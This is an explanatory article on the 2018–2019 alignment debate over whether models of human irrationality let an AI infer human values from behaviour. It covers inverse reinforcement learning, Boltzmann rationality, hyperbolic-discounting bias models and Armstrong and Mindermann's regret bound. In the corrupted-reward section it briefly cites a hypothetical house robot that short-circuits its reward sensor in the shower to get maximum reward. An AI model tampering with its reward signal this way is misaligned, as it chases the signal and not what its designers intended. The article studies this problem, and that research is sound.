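# Can better models of human irrationality make it possible to learn human values from behaviour? The debate of 2018 and 2019

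## What ambitious value learning asked for

Ambitious value learning is a proposed way to give a very capable AI system goals that are good for people. The system's designers would collect data on what people do, infer what people care about, and express this as a utility function, which scores possible outcomes by how much people want them. They would then build the AI to maximize that score.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, debated the plan in 2018 and 2019. The debate was mostly about human error. People misjudge risks and act on bad habits, so an AI that took every action as a sign of what someone wants would learn the wrong values. The plan therefore needs a bias model, an assumption about how people's choices depart from what would best serve their values. Researchers disagreed about where such a model could come from, and Stuart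 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that it can never be learned from behaviour alone.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

A woman who drives to work each morning can take either the motorway or a road along a river. Her policy describes what she does in every situation, including which road she takes when it rains, when she is late, or when an accident blocks a lane. Her reward function is a rule that scores situations and actions by how much she wants them. It might subtract points for every minute of driving and add some for the view. An observer can see at least part of her policy but has to infer her reward function.

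In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward function and learns a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem for an agent that behaves optimally. Even for such an agent, more than one reward function fits the behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any driver, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell therefore proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

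Real drivers do not behave optimally, so most researchers add some randomness. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options with higher probability, with random errors and no systematic ones. For a choice among a set of options, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in essentially this form:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

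Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, r(c) is the reward of that option, and the sum runs over every option c′ she could have chosen. The number β (beta) measures how rational she is. Suppose the river road has a reward of 2 for the driver and the motorway has a reward of 1. If β is 0, she picks at random and takes each road half the time. If β is 1, she takes the river road on 73% of mornings, and if β is 3, on 95%. As β grows without limit, the probability that she takes it approaches 100%. A whole drive is a chain of choices at junctions. For such chains, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a version of the formula that replaces the immediate reward with the long-run value of each action.

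To infer rewards from choices, a researcher assigns a starting probability to each candidate reward function and updates it with every observation, using Bayes' rule. For example, one candidate might score the river road a point above the motorway and another a point below, with even starting odds. With β at 1, each morning on the river road multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by about 2.7. After five such mornings in a row, the odds are roughly 148 to 1.

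Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by fixing only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average, then taking the probability distribution with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. That makes the formula a sensible default for someone who knows only the typical size of people's mistakes. It also means that the model cannot represent a mistake that people make in the same direction every time.

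### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In late 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered the main arguments about the plan in a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) treats the plan as a proposed solution to the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour that people would want from an AI system. Shah thinks it looks hopeless to write this definition by hand, because small errors can lead to bad results. But machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space, given enough data, which suggests learning the utility function from human behaviour. The plan is ambitious because an AI that maximises what people care about could make the world better for them than they could themselves, whereas one that copies people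 can at best match them.

Shah is concerned with the definition, not the engineering, so he assumes unlimited computing power and data. A researcher may even place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories of the life that led up to it, and record what the person does. These assumptions remove several serious practical problems, such as an AI acting on its utility function before it has finished learning it, or meeting circumstances so unlike its training data that the function no longer applies. If the plan fails even without these problems, better engineering will not fix it.

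Readers of the post doubted that there was a stable target to learn. One of them pointed out that a person with different memories might be a different person with different values, so the simulations would not reveal any single utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now and keeping her real memories. He conceded that anyone who still finds the target unstable has good reason to reject every scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility, not just this one. He also answered the complaint that people contradict themselves too often to have a utility function, replying that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions and find a function for which the best sequence is optimal. This shows that a suitable function exists if such a ranking does, but it gives no method for inferring the ranking from behaviour.

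Narrow value learning is a more modest aim. Shah describes it in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) as producing the behaviour that people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest form is imitation, which limits the AI to its supervisor's performance. Learning from a supervisor's preferences between behaviours can take the AI beyond that limit, because people can often judge a performance that they could not give themselves. Nearly all research on learning people's preferences is narrow value learning, including most research on IRL.

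Narrow and ambitious value learning differ in degree. A program that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, and one that works out her life goals and helps her achieve them is very general. A system that behaved well on every possible input would come close to the ambitious version. In ambitious value learning, though, people face situations for which they have not yet developed standards of judgement. Shah gives this as one reason researchers have to treat people as imperfect judges of their own good.

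### Why the plan needs a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post that Shah included in his sequence, reduces the task to its simplest form. The post assumes unlimited computation and access to a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the problems of scarce and noisy data. It is ambitious value learning under Shah's generous assumptions. Christiano considered it wide open, and very tough even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

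Christiano starts from the ordinary standard of machine learning, by which a more accurate model is a better one. Applied to human behaviour, that standard leads to a perfect predictor, and an AI that acts on the predictor's output does exactly what the person would have done, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, the AI must depart from her policy somewhere, which requires some account of which parts of the policy to keep and which to throw out. Christiano considers this account the central part of the approach, because any improvement on human performance has to come from it.

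Suppose the driver takes the river road on 73% of mornings and is often late for work. She may know how long the road takes and accept the delay for the view. Or she may believe that it takes twenty minutes when it takes thirty-five, and would switch to the motorway if she noticed. A perfect predictor would make the same forecasts in both cases. An AI that uses the Boltzmann formula concludes that she likes the river road, grows more certain with every trip, and recommends the road to her every day, which is bad advice if she has misjudged the time.

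An obvious reply is to ask her. Her complete policy includes her answers to every possible question, as well as what she would do if someone showed her a clock. A reader commenting on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed something similar: first learn how people would want their lives to go while they work out what they value, and then learn the utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah answered that the proposal still contains a bias model, which treats anything people do as a possible mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this better than most such models, but people can be wrong about how they want their lives to go too. For instance, they may ask not to be manipulated when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. Asking gives the AI more evidence, but someone still has to decide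 how much weight to give the answers.

Christiano also doubted that researchers could write down a good bias model. The ones in use were very simple, such as random noise in the observations or random choice weighted towards better actions. Human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is "reproductive success", which nobody wants an AI to maximise on people's behalf. He expected a full description of how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. A machine could not simply learn the description in the usual way either, because a model can predict decisions accurately without separating the good part of a decision from the bad part.

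The simple models are still in use, however. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the Boltzmann formula as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers typically keep β fixed, which treats every error as noise of the same strength. Horter and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Under the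 Boltzmann formula, the option that most people choose must have the higher reward, so a model trained on these answers learns to reward the wrong answer.

In some domains such errors do little damage. Christiano's example is driving from one point to another, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. There is good evidence for this. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They fitted a Boltzmann-type formula whose options were whole routes. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. Google researchers later applied IRL to a network of 200 million road segments in *Massively Scalable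 Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their suggested route exactly matched the driver's on about 50% of car trips worldwide, compared with 43% for a hand-designed formula of travel time plus penalties.

Both studies score a model by how well it matches what drivers did, so they measure imitation. A model that copies a driver's mistaken habit is scored as correct. This hardly matters for route suggestions, because people know roughly what they want from a drive and a bad route wastes only a few minutes.

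Christiano thought that the approach would probably fail for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions extend far beyond any simple domain. A planner's choices play out over decades and affect people the planner never thought about, and if most planners share a blind spot, data from more planners will not remove it. These are also the tasks on which people would most want an AI to outperform the available experts, so imitating those experts would not be enough.

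The plan's prospects depend on whether cognitive science can supply the missing bias model. Psychologists have spent decades documenting how people misjudge probabilities, discount the future and react to losses, and their findings seem useful for building a better one. But Skalse and Abate warn that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and its neighbouring fields. Christiano thought that enough progress in cognitive science might solve the easy goal inference problem, but that the answer was much more likely to be "Your question wasn't well defined."

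## Models of human choice with known biases built in

Before the debate started, some researchers had begun to build findings from psychology into methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, and used the model to infer such people's preferences from their choices. One of their motivating examples is a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit.

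The Boltzmann formula handles the smoker badly, because it can account for a large and frequent error only if the person is modelled as acting almost at random. But smokers are predictable, and they may be sensible about everything else. False beliefs do not explain the behaviour either. In the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and two co-authors describe a man who smokes even though he knows the health risks and has learned from several failed attempts to quit what the cravings are like.

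### Adding a bias to the inference

The richer method keeps Bayes' rule and changes the step that connects values to actions. That step is the planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner with a bias distorts how good each option looks to the person before it adds the Boltzmann formula's random noise. The distortion has some strength, k, which the learner (the program that does the inferring) does not know. So the learner gives starting probabilities to different values of k as well as to different reward functions, and updates them together:

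P(values, k | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, k) × P(values) × P(k)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, which the planner supplies, is the probability that someone with those values and that degree of bias would have made the observed choices. The learner computes the right-hand side for every combination of values and k, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

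Evans and colleagues concentrate on hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of temptation and procrastination. A reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. This fraction falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, a person who can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow counts the $110 as $55 and takes the $100. If she can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she compares $3.23 with $3.44 and prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100 instead. Exponential discounting, which reduces the value by the same percentage for each day of waiting, never produces this reversal.

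The same reversal can happen at lunch. Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 6 and enjoys it as she eats it. She values a salad at 10, but the benefit comes an hour later, when she feels well instead of sluggish. With k = 1 and delays in hours, the salad counts for 10/2 = 5 when she stands at the counter, less than the doughnut's 6, so she buys the doughnut from Monday to Thursday. On Friday a colleague takes orders an hour before lunch. The doughnut now counts for 6/2 = 3 and the salad for 10/3 = 3.3, so she orders the salad.

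Two learners observe her week. Both set β, the measure of how rational she is, to 1, and both assume that either the salad is worth 10 to her and the doughnut 6, or the other way round. The first learner uses the plain Boltzmann formula and ignores delays. Under this formula, a woman who valued the salad more would choose the doughnut less than 2% of the time, so each doughnut multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by about 55. Friday's salad cancels one of the four doughnuts, and by the end of the week the odds are about 163,000 to 1 that she prefers doughnuts.

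The second learner allows for discounting. It starts out thinking k = 0 (no discounting) and k = 1 equally likely, and scores four combinations:

| Worth more to her | Strength of discounting | Probability of the week's choices | Probability after the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | k = 0 | 0.0000001 | under 0.1% |
| Doughnut | k = 0 | 0.017 | 7% |
| Salad | k = 1 | 0.166 | 72% |
| Doughnut | k = 1 | 0.047 | 21% |

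This learner infers that she probably values the salad more, although she ate doughnuts on four days out of five. It also puts the probability that she discounts at 93%. Before Friday's choice, the same learner would have put the probability that she values the salad more at only 13%. A woman who prefers doughnuts has a 93% chance of choosing them four times running, compared with 29% for a woman who prefers salad but gives in to temptation. To tell the two apart, the learner needs to observe a choice made when the temptation is weaker.

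### Walks to a restaurant

Evans and colleagues applied this method to simulated walks on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest path to the café, but turns aside just before she arrives and eats at the doughnut shop next to it. Her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, since the other doughnut shop is closer to where she started. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop near the café, and eats at the café.

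Both women discount hyperbolically, but they differ in how well they predict their own behaviour. The model calculates how good an action a looks from a delay d like this:

EU(a, d) = U(a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(a′, d + 1)]

U(a) is the action's own utility, a′ is the next action the person expects to take, and E is the average over what might happen. The paper calls Alice a Naive agent. She predicts a′ as if she would still be looking at the options from a distance, so she expects to walk past the doughnuts. Beth, a Sophisticated agent, predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, because that is how the choice will look when she gets there, and so foresees that she would give in. Without the long way round, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, unless she valued the café highly enough to be sure of resisting.

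The model also allows for ignorance by giving each person a probability that a given shop is open, which she updates on what she sees. A complete hypothesis about someone consists of her beliefs, her utilities, her type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), the strength of her discounting and the amount of noise in her choices. Evans and colleagues gave each of these a flat starting distribution within fixed limits. They wrote the agents as short programs in a language that automates inference from choices to hypotheses, so adding another bias mostly means changing a few lines.

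The model infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnut shop, since she set off for it, but not by much, since she gave in. Beth's walk has more possible explanations if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

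In a third scenario, one person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model infers a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the person prefers the doughnut shop, treats the café visit as noise and can make only vague predictions about the next choice. The 59% rises if the model starts with a lower probability that people's choices are very noisy.

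To check whether these inferences were sensible, the researchers asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They then rated four explanations taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

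In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without any background on the walker. Few of their answers fell outside the categories the model could represent, and for each walk the model and the participants ranked the same three explanations as most plausible. Both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three meals and judged which food the person preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, against the model's 59%.

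The third result is weaker than it looks, because its margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. Still, if people took the most frequent choice as the preferred one, most of them would have picked the doughnuts. The first two experiments show more clearly that people explain odd behaviour by temptation and ignorance, as the model does. None of the experiments could show that the model had found anyone's real preferences, because the walkers were invented. The researchers took human judgement as the "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. Evans and colleagues named two priorities for later work, which were to find other standards to test against and to use more realistic settings.

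### Other limits on human planning

A companion paper by Evans and colleagues, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, adds several more biases to the same framework. In one scenario, you promise to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days, and then put the work off every day. Each day of delay leaves you slightly worse off, so you would have done better never to promise. An optimal planner would promise only if it was going to do the work, so a learner that assumes optimal planning infers that you care very little about helping and that your choices are very noisy. A learner that allows for Naive discounting infers that you care more than that, though still fairly little, because discounting explains part of the delay.

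In another scenario, a hiker named John chooses a spectacular peak with a small risk of death over a safer, duller one. John judges the danger by imagining a limited number of climbs. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90% chance that none ends in disaster, and the peak looks safe. A learner that assumes he weighed the risk correctly has to attribute his choice to how much he wants the view. The paper also models people who ignore everything beyond a certain point in the future. According to Kumar's summary, the paper shows that learners that assume optimal planning can make arbitrarily bad mistakes in such cases.

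People also simplify their decisions by choosing among routines they already know. Someone crossing a city might consider walking or taking a taxi and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. A learner that assumes she considered every option may infer that she likes taxis. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) added such routines to the model of how a person plans. It tested this method on a simulated taxi driver who prefers certain squares of a small grid, with about 6.7 million possible sets of preferences. After five trips, the method gave the correct set a probability of 0.55, without being told which routines the driver used. The standard method, which assumes Boltzmann rationality, gave it less than 0.03. In a version of the test where the learner was given the driver's routines, the standard method's probability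 for the correct set fell as it observed more trips.

The simulated driver planned exactly as the successful method assumed, so the comparison favoured that method. Cundy and Filan also used data from real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another to reach a target page. Because the game assigns the target, the researchers could check every guess. The program had to pick the real target over another article that was equally far away, so random guessing would score 50%. Adding routines raised its accuracy modestly, from 62% to 66%, but an earlier method with hand-built features did better. The number of possible explanations also grows exponentially as people have more routines to choose from, which Cundy and Filan considered a serious obstacle in realistic settings.

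Biased people may even be a better source of evidence than rational ones. Alice's detour put both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café, whereas a perfectly rational walker who went straight there would have set only a lower one. More generally, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that in three simulated environments, a learner with the correct model of an irrational person inferred rewards better than a learner with the correct model of a rational person, for some types and amounts of irrationality. The paper also proves that some irrational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour. If that carries over to real people, the biases psychologists have documented would help value learning, provided that the learner models them correctly.

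Researchers are still adding biases to these models. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, simulated people navigating with fading memories, and worked out how limited each person's memory was from fewer than 100 observed steps. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who choose badly because they are still learning what works. They prove that some methods can reliably infer these people's preferences, but that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

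### What the researcher supplies

In Evans's models, the researcher chooses the form of the bias, and the learner can estimate from data how strongly someone discounts. The learner considers only people who discount by the formula 1/(1 + kd), in a Naive or Sophisticated way, or who do not discount at all. Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), describes the paper as a way to infer a utility function "when you have an exact mistake model". Later researchers tried to learn the bias from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019).

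The researcher also decides which choices to attribute to the bias. The second learner at the lunch counter infers that the salad is worth 10 because its model puts the discount in the planner and the full value in the reward function. It therefore treats the four doughnuts as lapses and Friday's order as the better guide to what she wants. Evans and colleagues make the same choice by treating the undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences. They acknowledge that learning what people value "requires us to build in assumptions" about how preferences relate to behaviour.

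## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of values and biases

Evans and colleagues could infer preferences because they chose the possible biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how much an observer can learn without making that choice. They found that behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values, because for any values there are biases that would have led to the same behaviour. They presented their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018.

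### Planners and compatible pairs

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a person passes through a series of situations and takes one action in each, and that action affects which situation comes next. Her policy is π, her planner is p, and her reward function is R, which gives scores from −1 to 1. The equation p(R) = π means that someone with values R and planner p behaves according to π. Policies are deterministic to keep the notation simple, but the setting can also represent behaviour that looks random or depends on the past.

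The planner describes everything about how the person turns her wishes into actions, including her false beliefs, habits and lapses. For example, one planner finds the best policy for any reward function, while another discounts hyperbolically, as Alice does on her walk to the café. A planner must return a policy for every reward function, not only the person's real one, so Alice's planner also determines what she would do if she preferred noodles.

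A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching her longer would reveal nothing new. The observer must still choose among the compatible pairs, and this choice determines what she is taken to want and which of her actions count as mistakes.

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π (Theorem 1 of the paper). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem, that any planner able to return π does so for some reward function, is true by definition. Knowing the policy therefore excludes no reward function, though it does exclude some planners. For example, a planner that makes people eat everything in sight cannot account for someone who refuses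 cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and the planner it uses is an absurd account of a human being. But nothing the person does is evidence against this planner, so an observer who rejects it must be relying on something else.

### Degenerate pairs and the sign flip

The planner in the proof is called the indifferent planner, p_π. It and a reward function that is zero everywhere together describe someone who wants nothing and acts as she does for no reason.

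The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action the person takes and 0 to every other action. With this reward function, the greedy planner always picks the action she takes, so p_g(R_π) = π. On this account she is perfectly rational, and she wants to do exactly what she does.

Any planner p also has a negative, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite: (−p)(R) = p(−R). If both the planner and the reward function change sign, the two changes cancel:

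(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The negative of the greedy planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. Paired with −R_π, it describes someone who always does what she hates. These three pairs are degenerate because they reproduce the policy without explaining it.

The sign flip works on every compatible pair of values and biases, including sensible ones. Suppose a psychologist gives a detailed and accurate account of the values and biases of a woman who saves for ten years and buys a house. The flipped account makes the same predictions, but in it she wants to avoid owning a house and her biases make her act against that wish.

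### Cake at noon and at night

A woman refuses cake at noon and eats it at night. Suppose each choice scores +1 or −1 by her real values, or every choice scores 0 because she is indifferent. That gives five possible reward functions, and each fits her behaviour under a suitable planner.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her score for the day | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the same pattern whatever she wants | 0 | 0 |
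| To refuse at noon and eat at night | Always picks the best option | +2 | +2 |
| To eat at noon and refuse at night | Always picks the worst option | −2 | +2 |
| Health, so to refuse both times | Picks the best option, but gives in when tired at night | 0 | +2 |
| Pleasure, so to eat both times | Picks the best option, but is inhibited at noon | 0 | +2 |

The top three rows are the degenerate pairs, with −1 in place of 0 for the actions she does not take. The health and pleasure accounts are both believable, since most people know someone who diets all day and gives in at night, and someone who would enjoy a slice of cake at lunch but feels unable to take one in front of colleagues. The two accounts differ on which of her two choices was the mistake.

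There are four possible patterns of behaviour across the two occasions, and a planner assigns one of them to each of the five reward functions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible planners. Whichever reward function is true, 256 of these planners produce the observed pattern. An observer who starts out thinking that all planners are equally likely will therefore have the same beliefs about her values after seeing her behaviour as before.

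Suppose an AI that has adopted the health account decides for her the next day. It refuses the cake both times. If the pleasure account is true, she scores −2 when she could have scored +2. The AI's regret, how far its choices fall short of the best available by her true reward function, is 4.

A cautious AI would hedge by accepting cake on one of the two occasions. It would then score 0 under either believable account, for a regret of 2. No policy can guarantee a smaller regret, because a policy that scores x under the health account scores −x under the pleasure account. Its two regrets are 2 − x and 2 + x, which add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more.

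The woman also scores 0 under both accounts when she decides for herself. The AI can therefore get its best guaranteed score by copying her, and it cannot guarantee that it will do better than she does. But the reason for learning people's values, instead of imitating them, was to improve on their choices.

### The regret bound

The same limit holds in general. For any policy π that an AI follows, Armstrong and Mindermann state it as:

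max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π if R is the true reward function. The left side is the worst regret the AI could have, given that it does not know R. The right side is half the worst regret that any policy could have. In the cake example the maximum regret is 4, so the AI cannot guarantee a regret below 2. If all five reward functions are possible, any fixed plan can have a regret of 4, because one of the functions rewards exactly the opposite behaviour. If the AI tosses a coin on each occasion, its expected regret is at most 2.

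Armstrong and Mindermann took the bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who studied faulty reward signals in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot observes the reading but not the true reward. If the sensor could be wrong in any way, any of its readings might be false, whether the robot is in the shower or elsewhere.

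The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward of a state is 0.9 in one world, it is 0.1 in the other, and the sensor is faulty in a way that makes both worlds give the same reading. The robot cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps it takes, so any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other. In the human case, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor, and the sign flip creates the mirror image.

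Everitt and colleagues were not surprised by the result, because a sensor that can fail in any way has no reliable connection to the true reward. They then added assumptions, for example that the designers had made sure the sensor works properly in certain states. A similar assumption would help with the cake. If the AI knew that the woman thinks clearly at noon, it could reject the pleasure account. But this is a claim about when she makes mistakes, and the AI cannot establish it from her choices.

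A worst-case bound gives far-fetched accounts as much weight as plausible ones, so it may also seem too pessimistic. An AI that gave the health account a probability of 90% and the pleasure account 10% would expect to score 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 by refusing the cake twice, much better than copying her. But the AI could not get the 90% from observing her choices, because both accounts predict them equally well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the planners. The usual remedy is to favour simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue in the second half of their paper that this does not help.

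### Why more observation does not settle it

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found even in optimal behaviour into two kinds. One kind, called representational, arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policy is best. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The constant reward function, which fits any behaviour, also belongs to this kind. Amin and Singh regard representational ambiguity as superficial.

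Amin and Singh call the other kind of unidentifiability experimental. A driver who always takes the motorway may want to save time, or she may dislike bends. Her usual choice fits both explanations, but if roadworks made the motorway the slower route, she would switch only if she wanted to save time. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can freely choose the environments needs only a few to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. The proof assumes that the person behaves optimally in every environment.

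Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, which arises when the person may be irrational. The regret it causes can be large, and observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove it. To see why, suppose the observer also watches the woman one evening after she has had a long nap, and she refuses the cake. The health account predicts this. The pleasure account predicted that she would eat it, because on that account she was inhibited at noon. The observer has learned that her behaviour depends on tiredness, not the time of day.

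But the pleasure account fits all three observations with a small revision, in which she is inhibited whenever she is rested and tiredness frees her to do what she wants. This is the sign flip of the health account. If a planner picks the best option when she is rested and the worst when she is tired, its negative does the reverse. Further tests at parties, on holiday or after a glass of wine may each rule out a particular planner, but Theorem 1 applies equally to the longer record. So the observer could know exactly when she eats cake and still not know whether eating it or refusing it is the lapse.

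Both accounts can also explain her own opinion. If she says the next morning that she regrets the cake, the regret is sincere under the health account, while under the pleasure account it is more of the inhibition she feels when rested. Most people who know her would pick one explanation fairly easily. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation. They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is never settle what ought to be.

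Theorem 1 concerns only behaviour, so evidence about what goes on inside someone's head might reveal more about their values. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house, which only an opponent with the two remaining tens could beat. The opponent has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds them. The same call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

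If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code. Under one explanation, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. Under the other, it would estimate that chance from her opponent's behaviour and call if it was below one half. The code would show which explanation was right, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. For a human, someone would have to work out which brain states stand for which beliefs and wishes. In practice, an observer could also watch how she plays when she knows her opponent's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who interpret each other in this way already make a great many assumptions about what others want.

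### What behaviour reveals once the planner is known

The ambiguity shrinks a great deal if the observer knows the planner. Most recent work assumes the Boltzmann formula. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the full set of reward functions that produce the same Boltzmann policy in a given environment. If r is one of them, all the others have the form:

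r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might come next, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the person values future rewards. Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The formula adds Φ(s) to the reward in each situation and subtracts the discounted average Φ of the next one. Over a whole sequence of situations these changes cancel, except for the first Φ, which the person receives whatever she does, so her choices stay the same. Kang explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are, if they come from a single environment.

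One member of this set closely resembles a degenerate pair. The reward function r(s, a) = log π(a | s) scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and it fits any behaviour perfectly, as Rawat and Rust point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose a driver turns right at a junction on 95% of mornings, because the road on the right leads to a bridge. This reward function gives −0.05 for turning right and −3.0 for turning left. It predicts her driving exactly until the bridge closes. She would then start to turn left, but the reward function would still favour the right turn, because it attaches the value of reaching the bridge to the turn itself.

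Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, an option in each situation whose reward they take as given. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the model specifies the cost of a new engine. Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the data perfectly but may make wrong predictions about a changed environment. These views are compatible, because the choice of anchor can affect predictions only if the environment changes. An AI that acts on what it has learned will often change the environment.

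The other remedy is to observe the person in a second environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward function up to a constant, provided the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula. If the planner is unknown, a second environment gives no such guarantee.

Games are harder, because each player's best move depends on what the other does. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that if a player responds by the Boltzmann formula, an observer can recover the average reward of each response only up to constant shifts. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies sometimes cannot recover the exact reward function.

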